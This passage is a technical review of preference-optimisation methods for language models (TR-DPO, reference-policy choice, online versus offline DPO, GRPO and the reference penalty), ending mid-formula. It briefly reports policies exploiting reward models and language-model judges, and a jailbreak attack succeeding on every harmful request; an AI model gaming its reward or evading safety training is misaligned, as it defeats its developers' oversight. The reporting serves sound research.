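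The fixed-reference scores come from Meng and colleagues' work on SimPO, not from new training runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues copied that set-up, but a difference in software or tuning could still be mistaken for an effect of the method. Their own sweep of τ is a partial check. With τ = 256, training on UltraFeedback includes one reset, and TR-DPO scored 20.3, not far above the borrowed 18.2. The score climbed steadily as resets became more frequent, to 21.7 at τ = 128, 24.3 at τ = 64 and 27.7 at τ = 32, a trend that a mismatched baseline could not produce. For KTO, however, a single reset gave the best score, 20.7, and the more frequent resets used in the main comparison gave 16.5.

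Frequent resets helped Llama-3 but ruined Pythia, so the best settings differ greatly between models. Values of τ below 16, or an α of 0.9, made training and generation unstable. A developer would have to tune α or τ for each new model and dataset, in addition to β.

The improvement was also largely confined to chat judged by GPT-4. On MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests, the base model's average changed by less than half a point with any of the three methods. On school mathematics, soft updates lowered DPO's score from 78.0 to 74.2 but raised IPO's from 64.0 to 82.7. None of the methods made the models resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One automated attack succeeded on every harmful request tested, whether the reference was fixed or moving.

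### Whether a moving reference is a trust region

Gorbatovski and colleagues compare their methods to trust-region optimisation because each reference policy defines a range for the steps that follow. The exact solution of the penalised objective shows how far the comparison holds. Divide training into K stages, solve each one exactly and use its result as the next reference. The first two stages give

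π₁ ∝ π_ref exp( r/β )

π₂ ∝ π₁ exp( r/β ) ∝ π_ref exp( 2r/β )

where ∝ means equal up to a constant for each prompt. After K stages the policy is

π_K ∝ π_ref exp( Kr/β )

This is the optimum of a single run with penalty weight β/K, which explains why two rounds at β = 1 gave the same policy as one at β = 0.5 in the three-response example. Those two rounds moved the policy by 0.34 and 0.27 nats, but it ended 1.21 nats from the starting model. The penalty limits the drift in each round but not the total drift across rounds.

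IPO loses its main safeguard, the finite target for the gap, in the same way. Each reset returns the gap to zero but leaves the target at 1/(2β), so K completed stages allow a total gap of K/(2β).

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether lowering β could replace the resets, as this derivation implies, by training the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several values of β. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. Models trained with fixed and moving references scored about the same at small KL divergences from the starting model. At larger divergences, the fixed-reference models' scores declined earlier, while the moving-reference models reached a higher peak. The researchers concluded that lowering β was not enough.

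In this experiment, TR-DPO at β = 0.03 and DPO at β = 0.01 ended equally far from the starting model. With τ = 512, training on the dialogue data has two resets and therefore three stages, for which the derivation predicts exactly this threefold ratio between the β values. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the soft update gave a similar distance with a reference that changed at every step. TR-DPO's answers nevertheless scored much better than DPO's. TR-DPO also left both the chosen and the rejected responses more probable than DPO did, which suggests that less probability had moved to responses outside the data.

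Since the exact optima coincide, the benefit must come from incomplete optimisation or limited data. Both are plausible. When a pair has only one judgement, the DPO optimum is an infinite gap at any β, so the result depends on the path training takes and when it stops. Resets change that path. At β = 0.1, a pair with a gap of 20 nats has a gradient weight of 0.12. Halving β raises that weight to 0.27, whereas a reset sets every pair's weight to 0.5. Nobody has shown why the path with resets should lead to better text.

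A more basic difference is that TRPO collects a new batch after every step, whereas TR-DPO moves the reference but keeps the old data. After several resets, the penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, but the stored responses may give little information about that model. The name therefore fits how the reference moves, but the method lacks the fresh samples that justify a trust region.

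### Choosing a different fixed reference

A developer can also loosen or redirect the penalty without moving the reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO on UltraFeedback and kept the reference fixed in every run. One came from Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, from Llama 2. With the starting model as the reference, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores were:

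| β | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate text |

Lowering β from the common value of 0.1 improved the models up to a point, but lowering it slightly further made them much worse. Liu and colleagues traced this sensitivity to a few tokens whose probabilities changed enormously. The token that ends a response was the most affected. It became less likely as β fell, and responses grew longer. A penalty on whole responses does little to prevent such changes at single tokens.

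Removing the reference altogether gave worse results. With the policy's own log-probability as the reward, the Mistral model scored 12.8 at its best β, and its responses were twice as long as those of the best DPO model. This loss had neither SimPO's division by length nor ORPO's supervised term, so the result is not evidence against those methods.

Liu and colleagues then used stronger models as the reference in place of the starting model. The Mistral model scored highest, 20.3, with a later instruction-tuned Mistral as its reference, but that reference itself scored 20.6. With Llama-3 70B, which scored 34.4, it reached only 15.4, less than with its own starting model. Tulu 2 did better with Llama-3, which raised its score to 11.2, than with the later Mistral, which left it at 7.9, below where it had started. Liu and colleagues suspect that a reference has to resemble the model in training,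 perhaps by sharing its architecture or having similar pretraining data.

With a compatible strong reference, the best β was 1, about 50 to 100 times the best value when the starting model was the reference. A strong penalty is useful when the reference is worth approaching, so its role here differs from its role in RLHF. *Pre-DPO* (2025) extends this idea with a "guiding" reference that has already learned from preference data. In its tests, a guide trained on the same half of a dataset as the policy worked better than one trained on the other half. Such a reference probably helps by weighting the preference pairs more usefully, rather than by keeping the policy near its starting point.

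### Moving the reference and the data together

Iterative DPO replaces the old data with new responses from the latest policy. According to *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), several groups have improved results considerably this way. If the reference is also updated to the model that generated the latest responses, DPO's penalty measures distance from the policy that produced the current data, so it acts much more like a trust region than it does in TR-DPO.

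*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method called sDPO, which divides a dataset into parts and updates the reference as it trains on each part in turn. Each stage therefore uses pairs that the policy has not yet seen, but no fresh samples from the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* reports that another method, M-DPO, did better with a moving reference than with a fixed one.

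Drift across such cycles can be large. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) ran DPO in cycles, using the model at the start of each cycle as the reference, and looked for traits that grew stronger from cycle to cycle. When each cycle continued from the previous model, one trait, labelled "bliss", grew strongly with little loss of coherence, while a misalignment trait hardly grew. Two other traits did not grow in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model when every cycle restarted from the initial model. Restarting resets both the policy and the reference, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It still fits the derivation above, in which small penalised steps accumulate because nothing ties them to the starting point.

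A more recent comparison found much less benefit from a moving reference than the Llama-3 experiments did. *TUR-DPO* (2026) modifies DPO to account for uncertainty and often uses a slowly moving average of the policy as its reference. With models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the moving average scored 62.8% on school mathematics and 45.1% on open-ended questions, compared with 62.4% and 44.7% for a fixed reference. It also slightly improved calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The comparison is not a replication, because it used a different method and a reference that moved far more slowly than in TR-DPO, but it makes it less likely that a moving reference generally brings gains of ten points.

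### TRPA: a separate term for each limit

Nothing forces one reference policy to serve both purposes. Su, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Preference Approximation*, used two in a method for training models to reason. TRPA is an online method. The current model generates several responses to a problem, and fixed rules sort them into four levels, from badly formatted to fully correct. Responses at different levels form preference pairs. The loss is

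L_TRPA = −E[ ln σ( β ln( π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β ln( π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ) ] + λ E[ KL( π_old(· | x) ‖ π_θ(· | x) ) ]

The first term is DPO's and measures change from the reference policy. The second charges for distance from π_old, the rollout policy, as PPO's KL penalty did. The methods in this section compare as follows:

| Method | Policy in the log-ratios | Separate limit on each update | Responses |
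|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Starting model, or another fixed model | None | Fixed dataset |
| TR-DPO, hard | Policy of up to τ steps earlier | None | Fixed dataset |
| TR-DPO, soft | Weighted average of recent policies | None | Fixed dataset |
| sDPO | Model updated between parts of the data | None | Fixed dataset, one part at a time |
| Iterative DPO with a refreshed reference | Model at the start of the cycle | None | New in each cycle |
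| TRPA | Reference policy | KL from the rollout policy | New, from the rollout policy |

Su and colleagues also proved a bound modelled on TRPO's. The loss on pairs from the new policy is at most the loss on pairs from the old policy plus a multiple of √KL_max, where KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies for any prompt. They take this as a guarantee of steady improvement, but the bound is weaker than TRPO's. TRPO's penalty shrinks with the square of the step, while this one shrinks only in proportion to the step, as the gain does, so it may exceed the gain at every step size. The algorithm also replaces √KL_max with the average KL, because the slope of the square root becomes infinite at zero. At a KL of 0.01 nats, the square root is 0.1, ten times as large.

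The main experiment with TRPA used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained on logic puzzles with three to seven characters. The model's average accuracy rose from 19% to 94%, and it solved 86% of puzzles with eight characters, which were not in the training data. TRPA finished ahead of GRPO when it used a larger β for pairs in which the chosen response was fully correct, but below GRPO without this modification, so the limit on each update cannot explain the lead by itself.

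The same training showed no lasting likelihood displacement. On puzzles with three characters, the chosen and rejected responses both gained probability relative to the reference for the first 1,600 steps. After that, the rejected responses lost probability while the chosen ones kept gaining it. Su and colleagues attribute this to the constant supply of new responses, which a fixed dataset cannot provide.

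## Offline against online training: the experiments and the explanations

Su and colleagues credited fresh responses with preventing likelihood displacement, but TRPA differs from offline DPO in several other ways. Isolating the effect of fresh responses requires an experiment that keeps the loss the same and changes only the source of the responses.

It was not obvious that sampling new responses from the policy during training would help. A robot that tries a new movement can see whether it worked, but in preference training no person judges the new responses. An online method trains a reward model on the human comparisons and uses it to score the new responses, while an offline method trains the policy directly on the same comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the puzzle using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information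 theory. Processing a dataset can never add information about its source, so a reward model can at best preserve the information in the comparisons, and sampling from the policy adds none.

Two common arguments for online learning also look weak for language models. The first is that an agent that practises can learn to recover from its own mistakes, but a language model normally can't delete a token once it has written it. The second is that a reward is often simpler to represent than the behaviour that earns it, but developers usually make the reward model at least as large as the policy.

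### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran a controlled comparison at Google DeepMind. They used the IPO loss, which accepts pairs from any source, whereas PPO needs the policy's own samples. The offline version took its pairs from a fixed dataset. In the online version, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt and a preference model picked the better one. (A preference model is like a reward model, but it reads both responses together instead of scoring each one alone.)

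Tang and colleagues used four public sets of comparisons: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. As in Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiments, a large model replaced human judges. This judge had 11 billion parameters and relabelled all the training pairs. The policies and the preference models for online training each had 770 million parameters. The preference models learned only from the relabelled pairs, so both methods started with the same information about the judge's preferences.

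The judge compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline policy. Tang and colleagues plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the starting policy. They ran online training with one group of settings, which earlier work had largely tuned on the summaries. They pooled the offline results from several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, which gave offline training more chances to do well.

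Quality rose and then fell with both methods, the usual pattern of overoptimisation. At the same KL divergence, online training generally produced better responses. Its best policies also beat the best offline ones on all four datasets, by more on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two. Gao and colleagues had warned against using KL to compare how much two different methods have optimised, but the difference between the best policies doesn't depend on KL. Online training does require more computation, because it uses an extra model and constant sampling, and Tang and colleagues did not equalise computation between the methods.

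### Replaying the online data

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations. One was coverage, the idea that online training uses a wider variety of responses. To test it, they saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000 (4,000 steps of 32 pairs), and used them as an offline dataset.

Training on the online run's pairs in their original order repeats that run, because the same policy makes the same updates. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage over the ordinary offline data disappeared, even though the responses and labels were unchanged.

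The original order probably works better because the policy trains on each pair while it is generating similar responses. After shuffling, it trains on many responses that it rarely generates yet and others that it no longer generates. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the pairs do not have to match the policy's current responses exactly.

On Chatbot Arena, unlike the other datasets, training on the shuffled data came close to the online result, so coverage may explain most of the gap there. Developers still couldn't use this method to avoid online training, because they would need online training to collect the data.

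### Better data, better classifiers and larger models

Offline training might also do worse because mediocre models generated the responses in its dataset. To test this, Tang and colleagues generated both responses in each pair with the final policy of an online run, and labelled the pairs with the 11-billion-parameter judge. Offline training on these much better responses improved the starting policy only slightly. The theory of IPO predicts that the trained policy will beat the policy that generated the data if the data fully cover the possible responses, but a well-trained policy produces only a narrow range of them.

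Other mixtures showed which kind of data did help:

| First response from | Second response from | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Original dataset | Stronger |
| Starting policy | Online policy after 800 steps | Stronger |
| Online policy after 800 steps | Online policy after 4,000 steps | Weaker |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps | Online policy after 4,000 steps | Weaker |

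The starting policy had learned from both responses of every original pair, so the original dataset was close to the policy's own output. In both of the stronger mixtures, at least one response resembled that output. Neither high quality nor a large difference in quality between the two responses made up for a lack of this resemblance.

The third explanation was that a policy trained offline, which ranks pairs by implicit reward, might classify them less accurately than a separate preference model. It did. The preference models classified about 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. But accuracy had little correlation with win rate among the offline policies, and the online policies wrote the best responses despite classifying the original pairs slightly worse than chance.

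Tang and colleagues attribute this to whether the training pairs change. Offline training repeats the same pairs until the policy can rank them. Online training replaces the pairs as soon as the policy changes, so the policy never learns to rank any fixed set, but it keeps shifting probability towards better responses. The chosen responses in the original dataset became less likely under both methods, and the drop was larger under offline training. None of the policies could rank its own new responses significantly better than chance, which suggests that all of them were still far from the theoretical optimum.

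Tang and colleagues tested whether the pairwise loss caused the gap between online and offline training by replacing it with a supervised loss on the better of two responses. Online training still did better except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training did about as well or slightly better. With the supervised loss, the shuffled replay closely matched online training. Coverage therefore explains the gap better under this loss than under IPO.

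Larger policies did not remove the gap either. Tang and colleagues trained policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters with the same preference model. On two of three datasets, the shuffled replay came much closer to online training as the policies grew, but ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. These results don't show whether a much larger policy would close the gap.

These experiments used a simulated judge and T5 models, which were already old in 2024 and weaker than the best models of the time. Tang and colleagues expect the size of the gap to depend on the dataset. They don't conclude that offline methods must do worse, because a developer who keeps renewing an offline dataset is in effect training online.

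### PPO against DPO in 2024

In another direct comparison from the same year, Xu and colleagues found that online PPO outperformed offline DPO, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) report in *The Importance of Online Data*. Xu and colleagues also worked on improving PPO's implementation, which matters because DPO's early wins were against only a few versions of PPO.

Xu and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason. Every policy that RLHF can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but so do others, including some that favour responses the reference policy never gives. Song and colleagues object that this example depends on arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward and on judges who always agree. They set out to prove a similar result without these assumptions.

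### How often the responses need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline, semi-online and online training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their offline DPO runs used responses from the starting model. As in the online runs, an automatic check labelled the responses to mathematics problems and a reward model labelled the responses to chat requests. The runs therefore differed mainly in how often they updated the model that generated the responses.

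The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with two versions of GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
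| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | not tested | not tested | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

(Two column headings in the published chat table appear to have changed places. The assignment here follows a later table in the same work, which repeats some of the scores.)

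Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500, but only about a quarter of its gain on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge. Refreshing the responses every 100 steps was enough to match online training on mathematics. The standard errors on Math500 are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the small differences among the online and semi-online runs mean little. Online DPO and GRPO scored similarly, which suggests that the source of the responses mattered more than the choice between these two losses.

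A developer with more data can refresh the responses less often. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, and 32 steps covered all of them. Refreshing every 100 steps would have meant about three passes over the same responses, which Lanchantin and colleagues found too unstable.

Some of the semi-online and online runs updated the reference policy along with the copy that generated the responses, which confounds the comparison. In the mathematics experiments, online DPO with a fixed reference was more likely to collapse to very short responses. Part of the benefit of semi-online and online training may therefore come from updating the reference rather than from the new responses.

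The online runs showed little of the displacement that affects offline DPO, in which the chosen responses lose probability. Adding a supervised loss to protect those responses brought no benefit. The policies lost variety on mathematics, where the entropy of their next-token probabilities fell sharply. On chat, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, so Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-corrected reward to choose the final checkpoint.

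Training on fresh responses also did not protect skills outside the training task. Online DPO on chat requests alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and math prompts together raised it to 57.3, with an AlpacaEval 2 score of 65.6 as judged by GPT-4o.

### Does the data cover the policy?

Song and colleagues explain the gap by coverage, which they define in terms of the policies that training might produce. They assume that the reference policy generated the data and that true rewards lie within fixed limits. Global coverage requires a single constant C such that

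π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every policy π and every response y. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy, whereas local coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning.

Global coverage is very hard to satisfy. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of 0.8, the full response comes up about twice in ten billion samples, so covering a policy that always gives it requires C to be about five billion. No real dataset comes close to covering every such policy.

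Online training can work with less data coverage because it computes its reference penalty on fresh responses. This penalty can keep the policy in the region where the data are informative, even if the reward model is badly wrong elsewhere. Song and colleagues proved that, with incomplete coverage, a policy trained offline can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy.

A KL limit doesn't guarantee good local coverage, because a policy can still make a very rare response thousands of times more likely while barely increasing the KL divergence. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that C is reasonably small for policies near the reference.

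Their theory led to a hybrid method, HyPO. It applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and also samples responses from the current policy to measure and penalise the KL divergence from the reference. These samples need no labels, so HyPO needs no reward model. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's output to DPO's, and HyPO had a lower KL divergence. It also did better on AlpacaEval 2. Because HyPO uses the fresh samples only for the KL penalty, these results are good evidence that offline DPO's weaker reference penalty hurts its performance.

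The coverage explanation also fits the failure of offline training on responses from the best online policy. Those responses were good but gave little information about what the starting policy was likely to write. The explanation fits Lanchantin and colleagues' results too, since each refresh supplies data about responses the policy has recently begun to give.

The shuffled replay is harder to explain this way. Shuffling changes the order of the pairs but not what they cover, and IPO's loss over a fixed dataset has the same minimum in any order, so the difference must arise during optimisation. Better control of distance doesn't fully explain the advantage of online training either, because Tang and colleagues found that online training did better even at equal KL divergence.

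### Is checking easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues first prove that online and offline training have the same solutions if the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward and training finds the exact optimum. This holds however many comparisons there are and whatever responses they cover.

A simple case without a reference policy shows why. Suppose the reward model's output is the log-probability of a response under some policy, and the rewards that best fit the comparisons for three responses are log 0.2, log 0.3 and log 0.5. Online training then maximises this reward plus the policy's entropy. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to eʳ, where r is its reward, so the probabilities are again 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Offline training would have found them directly. With a reference policy, the same result holds for DPO if the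 network can represent the optimal policy.

A similar result holds for a method that treats demonstrations as chosen responses and the policy's own samples as rejected ones. With a linear loss, the method's average update is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning. The policy's samples make no difference on average because their quality hasn't been judged.

Swamy and colleagues find most support for the explanation that checking is often easier than generating. It takes much less skill to see that a summary omits the main point than to write a good summary. A network may therefore learn a fairly simple reward from a limited number of comparisons, even when it could represent a complicated one. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for such simple rewards, whereas offline training searches all the policies that fit the comparisons, including many that are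 not best for any simple reward.

They tested this and other explanations with Pythia models on Reddit summaries, using DPO as the optimiser for both kinds of training. They report evidence that three other explanations are not sufficient on their own: better control of the distance from the reference, easier optimisation with fresh samples, and a reward model's ability to learn from a wider range of data. They don't rule out a contribution from any of the three.

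Their account fits Tang and colleagues' finding that preference models classify pairs better than policies of the same size. It also explains how a method can gain from a reward model that contains no new information. But labelling a dataset with a good checker is not enough to close the gap, because offline training on the shuffled replay still fell behind even though the preference model had labelled every pair. If the account is right, most of the benefit must come from applying the checker to the policy's current outputs.

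### How much a separate preference model explains

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) give more of the credit to the preference model itself. They trained Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. In each of three rounds of iterative DPO, the current policy generated eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts, and a separate preference model picked the best and worst.

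This preference model started from the same supervised model as the policy and learned from the same pairs, but it estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than the implicit reward of a DPO policy did. It was also better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

One likely reason is that the implicit reward overfits more easily than a separate reward model. Zhang and colleagues randomised the labels in a training set, so there was no pattern to learn. DPO memorised the labels almost perfectly, while the separate model's loss stayed near chance. The separate model gives the whole response one score, using an output layer of about 2,000 parameters, whereas DPO sums the log-ratios of all the tokens, which come from an output layer of about 103 million parameters.

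Their offline method, DP3O, transfers the preference model's estimates to the policy. Let p̂ be the estimated probability that a judge would prefer the chosen response, and m that response's lead in implicit reward. DP3O sets a target

q = α + (1 − α) p̂

and minimises

L_DP3O = −E[ q ln σ(m) + (1 − q) ln σ(−m) ]

At α = 1 this is DPO. With α = 0.5 and p̂ = 0.7, the target is 0.85, and the loss is lowest when the lead is 1.73. A larger lead reverses the gradient. Like IPO, DP3O therefore stops widening the lead at a finite value, but that value depends on how clear the preference is for each pair.

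By Zhang and colleagues' figures, DP3O closed about half of the gap to iterative DPO, although they describe the two as comparable. The table gives win rates for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, averaged over comparisons with the supervised model's responses and with the dataset's chosen responses.

| Responses | Labels from the policy's implicit reward, or the original labels | Labels from a separate preference model |
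|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 63.3 (DPO) | 68.0 (DP3O, with probabilities) |
| New in each of three rounds | 66.8 (iterative DPO) | 72.7 (iterative DPO), 74.3 (iterative DP3O, with probabilities) |

Adding the preference model to offline training raised the win rate by 4.7 points, and using new responses without the preference model raised it by 3.5. Using both raised it by 9.4 points with ordinary labels and by 11 with probabilities. DP3O nearly matched iterative DPO's win rate against the supervised model's responses (82.7% compared with 84.3%), but was further behind against the dataset's chosen responses (53.2% compared with 61.1%).

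A separate preference model therefore explains part of the gap in this experiment, and new responses explain another part. But the preference model cannot explain the gap that Lanchantin and colleagues found, because their offline runs also used labels from a reward model or automatic check. The shuffled replay result is hard to explain this way for the same reason.

The evidence also comes from small models and only 4,700 training prompts. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, DP3O scored 17.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, compared with 15.1% for DPO. On Llama-3-8B, the scores were 19.3% and 18.2%. Zhang and colleagues took the DPO scores from earlier work by Meng and colleagues, so differences in training may account for some of the improvement.

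These explanations are partly compatible. A separate preference model learns a more reliable standard from limited data, and training on new responses applies that standard to what the policy currently produces. The penalty on fresh samples limits how far the policy can move into regions where the standard is unreliable. None fully explains why shuffling the same pairs does so much harm.

### The case for offline training

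Offline training takes less time. In the experiments with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO took 0.92 hours, DP3O 1.55 hours and iterative DPO 2.67 hours on the same four graphics processors. Much of the extra time in iterative training goes into generating and labelling new responses. Generating them takes longer when the policy is larger or the responses are longer.

Offline training is also simpler to run because it doesn't require text generation or a live reward model, and the developer can inspect all the training responses in advance. A fixed dataset can include careful human judgements that would be too slow to collect for each new batch. DPO may be the better choice for a team that has a good dataset but too little computing power for online training, even though its improvement is smaller.

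Bad labels strengthen the case. Zhang and colleagues reversed some of the training labels at random and measured the same average win rates:

| Labels reversed | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 39.9 | 11.3 |

With 30% of the labels reversed, DP3O overtook iterative DPO. With 45% reversed, iterative DPO's final policy beat the supervised model only 17% of the time. The noisy labels had produced a poor preference model, and each round trained the policy further on that model's mistakes. The same labels also harmed offline training, but it did not apply their errors to new responses.

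Semi-online training keeps much of the convenience of offline training, which weakens the case for training fully offline to save resources. The copy of the model that generates responses doesn't change between refreshes, so a developer can produce many responses in parallel without waiting for the next update. DPO also needs only two responses per prompt in each training step, while GRPO uses a larger group. If an automatic check is available and prompts are plentiful, occasional refreshing is probably better than fully offline training.

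### Offline and online stages in one model

Developers adopted offline DPO soon after its publication, for example in the open chat model Zephyr in 2023. Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that the most capable models nearly always relied on a reward model and online reinforcement learning instead. They also noted that online training produced OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason before they answer. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO on tasks with and without verifiable rewards.

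A developer can also use the two kinds of training in sequence. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to adjust a loudspeaker's sound. Given a request such as "make it warmer", the model had to output two numbers in a strict format. The reward came from a map of which settings people liked, based on about 90,000 user reactions.

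Models trained with offline DPO often stopped following the required format when β was low. The training pairs could not penalise every kind of malformed output the policy might later produce. GRPO gave each malformed output the lowest reward as soon as it appeared, and its models kept following the format even without a reference penalty. However, GRPO needed enough responses per prompt. In a separate test with β = 0.5, the smaller model followed the format 81% of the time with two responses per prompt and 100% with eight.

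GRPO followed by DPO gave the best results. Stylianou and colleagues used the GRPO model to generate most of the pairs for the DPO stage, and also as that stage's starting point and reference policy. They added the most popular settings from the map when the model had not found them. In a blind listening test, people rated the 1.5-billion-parameter model's settings about as highly as GPT-4o mini's.

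This arrangement is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that offline pairs work best when they resemble the starting policy's own responses. The online stage taught the model to follow the format, and the offline stage then refined its choice of settings using pairs that mostly came from the model itself. But the task had an unusually small range of valid answers, so the result is weak evidence about general chat models.

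## Whether online training still needs the reference penalty, 2024 to 2026

The loudspeaker models trained with GRPO kept to the required format even without a reference penalty. In 2025, several groups training models to reason dropped the penalty, although GRPO, the algorithm they started from, includes one. The penalty had kept the policy near text that the reward model could score reliably, and had helped protect abilities that the reward didn't measure. Reliable scoring is less of a concern for reasoning models because a program can check many of their answers, but this doesn't settle whether their other abilities still need protection.

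### GRPO moves the penalty

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid PPO's value network, which is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to train when only the last token gets a score. GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G) ) / std(r₁ … r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the response gets this same advantage. If one of four answers is right, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the question gives the policy no direction to move in.

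GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio between π_θ and π_old, but it moves the reference penalty. PPO training subtracts the penalty from each token's reward before computing the advantages, which therefore mix the quality of an answer with its distance from the reference. GRPO computes the advantages from the rewards alone and puts the penalty in the loss:

L_GRPO = −E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ( Cᵢₜ − β Dᵢₜ ) ]

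Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, C is PPO's clipped term for one token, and D is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference at that token.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives another reason for the move. PPO penalises the total divergence over a response, which may discourage long responses. At 0.01 nats per token, it penalises a 100-token response for 1 nat and a 1,000-token response for 10. GRPO averages over the tokens, so it penalises both for 0.01 nats. This avoids penalising long chains of reasoning more than short ones, but the average barely reflects the total divergence that Cohen and colleagues advised developers to monitor.

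The first GRPO model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 64 responses per question with β = 0.04. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek took only one gradient step per batch. Every ratio is still 1 at that step, so the reference penalty limited the policy's changes but clipping had no effect. The rewards came from a learned reward model. In an iterative version, DeepSeek retrained the reward model on the policy's latest responses and reset the reference to the current policy each time.

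### Why reasoning models dropped it

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University removed the reference penalty in *DAPO* (2025), a modified GRPO for long reasoning. They argued that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. If so, a penalty could hinder training, but the movement could still be harmful. Their reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, so there was no learned reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

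A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, when trained with DAPO, compared with 30% when trained with plain GRPO. The researchers measured the contribution of each of their other changes, such as a higher upper clipping limit, but did not separately test removing the penalty.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give a better argument for removing the reference penalty. A rule that compares a final answer with the known solution works equally well on any response, so unlike a reward model's scores, its scores stay reliable however far the policy moves from the reference model. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

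Their method, Dr. GRPO, makes two further changes. It stops dividing by response length, because that division penalises each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer a tenth as strongly as each token of a wrong 100-token answer, and so encourages long wrong answers. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 43.3% on the same competition after 27 hours on eight graphics processors. All these runs had β = 0, so they show that training can work without the reference penalty but not that it works better.

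The argument for removing the penalty applies only to rewards that are hard to game. Liu and colleagues themselves say that the penalty helps when the reward comes from a model trained on people's preferences. In the gold-reward experiments, the penalty worked much like early stopping, so a developer who removes it in that setting must find another way to stop training before quality falls. The same caution applies to language-model judges, which policies have learned to exploit even in mathematics.

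### An accurate estimate can give a wrong gradient

Some training programs that include the penalty do not apply it as intended. The exact KL divergence between two policies is a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate it from the sampled tokens. With u for the reference policy's probability of a sampled token divided by the trained policy's, the two common estimators are

k1 = −ln u

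k3 = u − 1 − ln u

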